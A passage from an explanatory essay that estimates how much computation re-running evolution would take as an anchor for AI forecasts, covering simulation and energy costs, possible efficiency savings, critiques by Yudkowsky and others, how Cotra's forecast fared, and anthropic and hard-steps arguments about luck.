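| Global atmosphere, 10 km columns | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^13 times less |
| The same, charged at the machine's top speed | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^11 times less |
| Minecraft over the whole Earth | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^37 | 6,000 times less |
| All neurons, by Cotra's estimate | 10^25 | 10^41 | |
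| A physics engine for each of 10^21 animals | 4 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^46 | 400,000 times more |
| Every cell of 10^21 worms | 3 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^55 | 3 × 10^14 times more |
| Every bacterium | 3 × 10^45 | 3 × 10^61 | 3 × 10^20 times more |
| Atoms, at one FLOP per second each | 10^44 | 10^60 | 10^19 times more |
| Atoms, with realistic time steps and forces | 5 × 10^62 | 5 × 10^78 | 5 × 10^37 times more |

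The figures for physics engines and cells are based on the full capacity of the chips, which programs rarely reach. The actual amount of arithmetic is probably several times lower, but that makes little difference in a table that spans 51 orders of magnitude.

### How much detail intelligence needs

A simulation can leave out any detail that doesn't affect which animals leave descendants, or that affects them only at random. For example, a program can kill the occasional animal at random instead of tracking each falling rock. Other details are harder to replace. A random number can stand in for a disease that never changes, but not for real parasites, which evolve in response to their hosts. If simulated stones can't chip, an animal gains nothing from being clever enough to make a hand axe. The designers would therefore have to know in advance which properties of stone, fire or disease would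 eventually matter.

Earth's history doesn't show how much detail a simulated world would need for general intelligence to evolve, because Earth is a single case and had every level of detail at once. Experiments with simple worlds haven't settled the question either. Several stopped producing anything new, but richer worlds might stall as well.

The argument for simulating atoms is weak. Selection changes DNA, but a program can store a genome as text and use rules to turn it into an animal, much as Avida runs a digital organism's genome as a program. Nobody knows whether such rules could be rich enough to lead to intelligence. That uncertainty makes the atomic total a very cautious upper limit, but it is no reason to think that intelligence needs nearly that much computation.

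Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the least detailed world that would be enough. They spent about 15 hours on that question and another 5 on how the computation would grow with the size of the simulation, then gave up on both. Each way of simplifying the world raised a new problem:

- They could include only what human senses can detect, but that would leave out the microbes that influenced human evolution.
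- They could simulate one enclosed region, but conditions inside would still depend on the climate outside.
- A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and fewer organisms, and therefore fewer mutations. Changing the habitats more often might compensate, but they didn't know how often or how drastically.
- They could skip the periods when nothing relevant to intelligence happened, but only if they knew which periods those were.

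They also objected, more fundamentally, that a simulation of a smaller, simpler world would depend on guesses about what evolution could have done without. The evolution anchor appeals to people because it uses what evolution actually did. Twenty hours is a short attempt, and a longer one might narrow the range, but any minimum world would still be a guess until somebody ran it.

### Machines and energy

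Simulating even the neurons alone is far beyond any existing computer. It would take 10^41 FLOP, as much computation as 200 trillion training runs the size of Grok 4's. A leading AI chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at low precision and uses about a kilowatt. Finishing in a year would take 1.6 × 10^18 such chips, or about 200 million for every person alive.

At that efficiency, one joule powers about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, so the whole computation would use 5 × 10^28 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so this is about 80 million years of current consumption, or 12,000 years of the sunlight in Erdil's energy budget for the Earth. The true figure would be a few times higher, because chips seldom run at full speed and data centres also need cooling.

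Better chips could greatly reduce the energy needed. Simulating the neurons would take only 50 to 500 years of the world's current energy use if chips ran at the Landauer limit at room temperature, using Erdil's figure of 100 to 1,000 bit erasures per FLOP. Computers that erase fewer bits could in principle use even less. Engineers don't know how to get close to the Landauer limit.

With present chips, running a physics engine for every animal would use at least 2 × 10^34 joules, nearly two years of the Sun's output. Simulating every cell of the worms would use more than a tenth of the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. Simulating atoms would, by the corrected total, use far more energy than all the stars in the Milky Way will ever emit.

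#### Winfield's estimate

In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield conjectures that a non-trivial simulation of a complex system always uses more energy than the system itself. He estimates that a simulated robot with a neural network about the size of *C. elegans*'s used 9 joules an hour, compared with 0.004 for a real organism weighing a milligram. He adds that during a two-hour match, AlphaGo used about 50,000 times as much energy as Lee Sedol, the Go champion it defeated in 2016.

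The conjecture can't be true at every level of detail. The Earth Simulator used a few million watts to run a model of the atmosphere 57 times faster than real time, while the real winds dissipate about 10^15 watts. Winfield says the difference depends on how faithful the simulation is. For a close copy of an animal, he is probably right. If so, we can't use the energy that life used to estimate what a detailed re-run would need. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same point about Erdil's energy estimate.

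To estimate the energy needed to evolve human-equivalent AI, Winfield used the formula

E = g · p · e

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. Comparing the synapses of a human brain with those of *C. elegans*, he suggested that e could be 10^10 to 10^12 times higher for a human-level creature than for the worm-like robot. He settled on 10^17 joules per test. He then multiplied by a million to cover population size, generations, other species that evolve alongside, and repeated attempts after failures. The result is 10^23 joules, about 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

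Both inputs look wrong, in opposite directions. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for a 20-year life. Current chips could do that with 3 × 10^11 joules, about 300,000 times less than Winfield's estimate, though this leaves out the body and surroundings. Part of the difference may arise because Winfield scaled up all of the simple robot's 9 joules an hour, some of which was presumably used to simulate its body.

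A million tests, however, is very few. A population of a thousand would use them up in a thousand generations, with none left for other species or failed runs. Winfield himself calls the figure very optimistic. The human line alone has had about 2.4 × 10^9 lives since it split from the chimpanzees, assuming 10,000 individuals per generation. Simulating those brains for 20 years each would take a little more energy than the world now uses in a year. That again leaves out bodies and surroundings, and the simulation would have to start from an ape that evolution had already produced.

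## Why engineers might need less than evolution spent, or more

The totals so far are for a computer that repeats what evolution did, no more efficiently. Engineers could probably leave out much of that work, but a single repetition might not be enough.

### Where natural selection wastes effort

Natural selection favours traits that leave more offspring, and greater intelligence doesn't always do so. Shulman and Bostrom point out that better brains can use more energy and take longer to mature, and that an animal likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Much selection also goes into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites. A breeder who chose parents by intelligence alone would avoid all this. The time a gene takes to spread is inversely proportional to its advantage, so selecting ten times as strongly for better brains would take about a tenth as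 many generations. Worden suggests that a tenth of selection's information might go to the nervous system, which also implies a saving of about a factor of ten. The share that went to general intelligence was presumably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

Populations may have been larger than the search needed. Cotra notes that their size depended on how many animals a habitat could support, and thinks they were probably far too large for an efficient search. As a rough calculation, if a generation of 10^21 worms were divided equally among a million species, which don't share genes, an error rate of 10^-8 per DNA letter would produce any particular one-letter change about 3 million times per generation in each species. A few hundred times would usually be enough for a useful change to spread, even though most copies die out by chance, so this is roughly 10,000 times more often than necessary.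 A particular pair of changes would appear together in a newborn worm only about once in a hundred generations in each species. Populations could therefore be about 10,000 times smaller if single changes are enough, but no smaller if improvements need two at once.

Survival is also a noisy test. In Paixão and colleagues' model, a population of a thousand loses 98% of mutations that give a 1% advantage, so an engineer who kept them all would need about a fiftieth as many mutations. A better test might save more. If a mutation raises the chance of survival from 50% to 50.5%, distinguishing its effect from luck takes about 80,000 lives with the mutation and 80,000 without it. Measuring the ability directly might take only a few trials, which would be a saving of 10,000 times or more for one mutation tested alone. The saving is smaller in a sexual population, where each life tests many mutations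 at once.

Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and natural selection can't use past failures to avoid similar mutations. Avoiding lethal mutations would probably save little computation, because many of them kill an embryo before it has a working brain, and Cotra's total counts only computation in nervous systems. Predicting less drastic failures could save more. In the experiments on the enzyme NucB, the campaign that used a model to learn from failed variants needed roughly a tenth as many variants as the one without a model.

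Animals don't inherit what their parents learned, though parents can teach them some of it. A simulated animal could start with a copy of its parent's trained brain. If this cut each test from a 20-year upbringing to one day, it would reduce the simulated time by a factor of about 7,300. Shulman and Bostrom likewise think that a program could judge an animal's competence with far fewer operations than the animal's brain performs in a lifetime. But an engineer who wanted to evolve a better ability to learn would still have to let the simulated animals learn something.

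### How large the total saving might be

These factors overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. A less noisy test, for example, also reduces the population needed. Shulman and Bostrom say the total could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows, and they doubt it would be enough to make re-running evolution practical.

A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, enough for 2 billion training runs the size of Grok 4's. A saving of 10 orders would leave enough for 20,000 such runs. A saving of 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, which a good graphics card can perform in about two minutes, so a saving that large is hard to believe when applied to her total. It is easier to believe for the most detailed simulation in Shulman and Bostrom's range, where it would leave 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 took.

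Cotra expected engineers to improve on evolution but still centred her estimate on 10^41 FLOP, partly to keep it consistent with her other estimates. She estimated that training a very large neural network would take 10^38 FLOP if the network received useful feedback only after about a year of experience. The evolution anchor describes less efficient methods than gradient training, so she thought it would be strange to reduce it below that figure.

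Another of her estimates, 3 × 10^33 FLOP, assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 7.5 × 10^8), also trained on feedback that takes years to arrive. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network. Compared with the anchor, these two estimates imply that using gradients saves about 3 and 7.5 orders of magnitude of compute, even with feedback as slow as evolution's.

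### What AI systems have done with less

AI systems provide some evidence about how much less computation engineers might need than evolution used. Cotra's example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* player, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. For this comparison she assumed that all our ancestors' nervous systems together performed 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than in the anchor. At that rate, evolution performed as much computation in about a thirtieth of a second as AlphaStar's training did in total. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, she argues, AlphaStar should be only as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

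The comparison is loose because AlphaStar can't find food or escape a predator, and there is no common scale for ranking it against a jellyfish. A thirtieth of a second of evolution also doesn't work as a small search, since hardly any animal completes its life in that time. But the example shows that learning a difficult skill can take far less computation than evolution used in total. Cotra says the same of recognising objects and controlling movement, which natural selection strongly favoured in animals.

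Newer systems have broader abilities, including writing software and solving difficult mathematics problems. Training one of them, Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution at the anchor's rate, about 14 orders of magnitude less than the anchor's total.

The research organisation METR estimates the longest task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete at least half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The computation used to train that model isn't public, but even a run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's would be 12 orders of magnitude below the anchor. These results make it unlikely that training is as inefficient as natural selection, but they don't prove that 10^27 FLOP is enough for general intelligence,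 because researchers disagree about whether any current system has it.

#### Who paid for the training data?

Language models had help that evolution didn't, because they learn from text by people whose abilities came from evolution and culture.

Culture alone doesn't close the gap. By the earlier estimate, writing 18 trillion tokens took human brains about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. About 10^11 people have ever lived, so at Cotra's 10^24 FLOP for the first 32 years of a life, everything human brains have ever done comes to roughly 10^35 FLOP. That is still a million times less than the anchor. The total reaches 10^41 FLOP only if it includes the evolution of the people themselves.

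Some game-playing systems, such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, learned from their own play without human games, although people supplied the rules or simulator, the reward and the learning algorithm. AlphaStar, by contrast, first learned to imitate human players. Nobody has built a system for general knowledge and reasoning that learned without human data. Engineers can use existing text, so they do save computation in practice, but we can't infer from that saving how much computation intelligence would take if no intelligent beings had existed before.

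### Yudkowsky's case against biological comparisons

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that such comparisons are almost useless for forecasting. The essay begins with Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a human brain performs 10^13 operations per second and used this to predict human-level AI around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed years before 2010, but human-level AI didn't follow.

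Yudkowsky argues that the computing power AI requires depends on how much people know about building it. Forecasters can extrapolate the growth of computing power, but they have no graph of that knowledge, or of how much computing power AI would require at each level of it. Biology supplies one data point, and it comes from a process very unlike engineering.

Yudkowsky makes the same objection to a calculation from around 2006, which estimated that all the brains before modern humans had performed about 10^43 operations. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. He thinks that evolution and engineers use computation just as differently, and that we overlook this because we understand it less well.

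He also expects that a mind could run on less computation than a brain. Neurons typically fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do most of its work in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slower parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true. This argument is about running a mind rather than finding one, but it still matters for the anchor because any saving in each simulated brain would apply to the whole search.

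The 20-watt example is a good reason not to treat evolution's total as a best guess. It is less effective against using the total as an upper limit, which only requires that engineers be able to do at least as well as evolution, by whatever method. Cotra's forecast relies mainly on the upper limit. She gave a 90% probability that the evolution anchor, or less computation, would be enough with 2020 algorithms, and most of that probability went to lower estimates.

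Yudkowsky also expects AI to advance through new paradigms, which would make extrapolating from 2020 methods misleading. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise a reply by Carl Shulman and another commenter, who argue that progress in software has depended mostly on available computing power. They think researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power fairly quickly, so new ideas tend to come after hardware improves. Jennifer Lin agrees with Yudkowsky that a new paradigm may be necessary, but thinks it could take much longer than 30 years.

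### How Cotra's forecast turned out

In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander wrote that Cotra's report gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Four years later, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he concluded that she was right about the importance of computing power but that her date looked about twenty years too late.

The largest error concerned algorithms. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Algorithms for leading models improved much faster. Alexander uses a 2025 review by John Crox, based on data from Epoch AI:

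| Growth per year | Cotra's and later forecasts | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 30% | about 200% |
| Effective computation, including better algorithms | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. For the evolution anchor, growth of 3.6 times a year would cover 14 orders of magnitude in about 25 years, and 10.7 times a year would do so in about 14, if either rate could last that long.

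The forecast's success or failure is weak evidence about the evolution anchor, because the anchor had little influence on the forecast. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except the one based on the human brain with feedback after hours to days barely changes the model's forecast. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10^41.) Marius Hobbhahn, whose critique Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, would reduce the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

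Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by 2026, and progress had mostly been smooth enough to measure. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra forecast, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because people would find better ones, and the first possibility now looks more likely.

### Reasons to expect a higher total

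Engineers might also need more than 10^41 FLOP. Cotra considered that training methods might get stuck in poor solutions, however large the network, or that the necessary network might be far larger than she assumed. She gave a 10% probability that the requirement would exceed the evolution anchor. She could see a case for 25%, but not for 50% or more.

Lin argues that evolution also searched a much larger space of designs than AI researchers do. Brains have complicated feedback connections and change their structure during life. If general intelligence depends on such features, engineers may have to search a space that they can't yet define. In principle, the computation needed to try every design in that space would be an upper limit, but Lin doesn't give a figure. Simulating bodies and surroundings could also add a great deal of computation.

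#### The evidence that every civilisation has

The total could be much higher still if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. Because of this observation selection effect, estimating the odds from our own case is like estimating the odds of a lottery from interviews with winners.

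Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers in some class, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories in which more observers like you exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin toss. Everyone knows that if the coin lands heads, ten people will wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people will wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000.

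| | Odds before you see your room number | Odds if your room is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | even | 100 to 1 for heads |
| With self-indication | 100 to 1 for tails | even |

Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers. If easy and hard evolution of intelligence started with equal odds, easy would become 10^1000 times as likely as hard, and even evidence of a trillion trillion to one for hard would barely change that. Shulman and Bostrom add that the assumption doesn't favour the greatest possible ease, since if intelligence evolved very quickly, there would be few planets like ours, where it took billions of years.

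Many people distrust a rule that settles a biological question with so little biology. The rule also requires anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that we live in one. With self-sampling alone, our existence doesn't favour either answer to the biological question, so the evidence has to come from features of Earth's history that observers weren't bound to find.

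### Intelligence in birds and octopuses

In convergent evolution, separate lineages develop similar abilities. Octopuses and crows, for example, evolved complex learning separately from us. Our ancestors had to become intelligent for us to be here, but octopuses and crows didn't have to. If complex learning were extremely unlikely to evolve, we would expect to find it only in our own line.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to develop large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. The lineage of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

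Later work on birds strengthens the case. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues reported that similar sensory circuits in the brains of birds and mammals develop from different regions and at different times. They concluded that the circuits evolved independently.

In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three remaining explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are simple nervous systems. The step from a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence to ours may be very unlikely. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Such luck could be hard to notice. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

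No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this is limited evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. The first species to develop advanced technology may prevent others from doing so by taking over their habitats or driving them extinct. Convergent evolution is good evidence that complex learning was not a rare accident once nervous systems existed, but it is much weaker evidence about the origin of neurons or the last step to human intelligence.

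### Hard steps and their timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took most of the Earth's habitable period to appear. There is no obvious reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If that time were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, so most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

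One model assumes that evolution must pass through several hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the planet remains habitable. Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example about locks. Suppose people have one hour to open five locks in order, by guessing. Some locks take minutes on average, and others take years. Nearly everyone fails, but among those who succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time, because anyone who spent most of the hour on one had no time left for the rest. Even a lock that would take a million years on average is usually open within about 20 minutes. The time left at the end is about as long as the time between hard locks.

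The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to tⁿ. If a planet completes them within its habitable period T, the chance that it has finished by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. The Earth is 4.54 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, about one successful planet in five would have finished this early. With a hundred, the chance would be about 4 in 10 billion. Under this model, evolution could therefore have needed a few very lucky steps, but not hundreds.

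It also limits how much luck recent history could have involved. If the appearance of humans was the last of seven hard steps, the chance that another occurred in the preceding 6 million years is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has probably occurred since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

One kind of luck would not show up in the timing of evolution. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear usually can't develop into a human-level brain and prevents better designs from replacing it. Most planets would then never produce human-level brains, and the few that did would have an ordinary timeline.

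#### Converting luck into computation

Ege Erdil used Hanson's later work to estimate how much this luck might add to the evolution anchor. In Hanson's model, about one expanding civilisation arises per 10^20 planets, after about 6 hard steps (plausibly 3 to 12). Simulating 10^20 planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to the computation.

One longer simulation would need far less computation than many repeated ones. If a run's chance of success is proportional to tⁿ, where t is its length, a run k times as long is kⁿ times as likely to succeed. Raising a chance of 10^-20 to roughly even odds then takes a run about 10^(20/n) times as long.

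| Hard steps | Chance that a successful planet finishes as early as Earth | Extra length of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 5 million times |
| 6 | 27% | 2,000 times |
| 10 | 11% | 100 times |
| 12 | 7% | 50 times |

Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's conclusion as an increase of up to six orders of magnitude, which is close to the result for three steps. The figure depends heavily on Hanson's estimate of how rare civilisations are. If only one planet in 10^1000 succeeded after six steps, the extra factor would be about 10^167.

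Erdil also gives a reason to make no adjustment. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, but the abilities that matter for general intelligence may all have evolved in the last 10 million years. He suggests that this was too fast for a hard step, so any luck would have been in earlier events that an AI designer can ignore. But the intervals in Carter's model are waiting times, and a rare event can happen quickly after a wait of 300 million years. The start of human intelligence could have been such an event. Shulman and Bostrom's limit of one recent hard step allows for that.

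In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues challenge the idea that there were any hard steps. They argue that the Earth's changing environment set the pace of evolution. Animals, for example, could not evolve until the air and oceans contained enough oxygen. Steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, if the other lineages died out or the first one kept later ones from becoming established.

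If they are right, a long delay isn't evidence of a difficult search. A simulation could provide oxygen from the start and skip much of the wait. Their argument gives an alternative to hard steps as an explanation for the timing, but it doesn't establish how likely intelligence was once conditions were suitable.

### When evolution's total is an upper bound

For engineers who can use human knowledge and data, 10^41 FLOP is probably a generous upper bound. Current systems can do a great deal with about 14 orders of magnitude less compute, and developers can keep improving their methods instead of copying natural selection. The bound is unproven because nobody has yet shown that these methods lead to general intelligence, but Cotra's 10% chance of needing more now looks too high.

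Engineers who want to evolve intelligence from simple nervous systems without human data might need more than 10^41 FLOP. Simulating a simple body for each animal would multiply that figure by 400,000, and Erdil's largest adjustment would multiply it by another million, giving 4 × 10^52 FLOP. Savings of 12 orders of magnitude would more than cancel these increases. Shulman and Bostrom consider savings that large possible, but nobody has demonstrated them in a search for general intelligence.

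No finite total securely bounds how hard it is for evolution to produce intelligence on a typical planet. Under the self-indication assumption, it is very unlikely to be extremely hard. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, evidence from convergent evolution and the timing of evolutionary steps rules out many ways evolving intelligence could be improbable, but one extremely unlikely step, such as the evolution of the first neuron, would still fit everything we observe.
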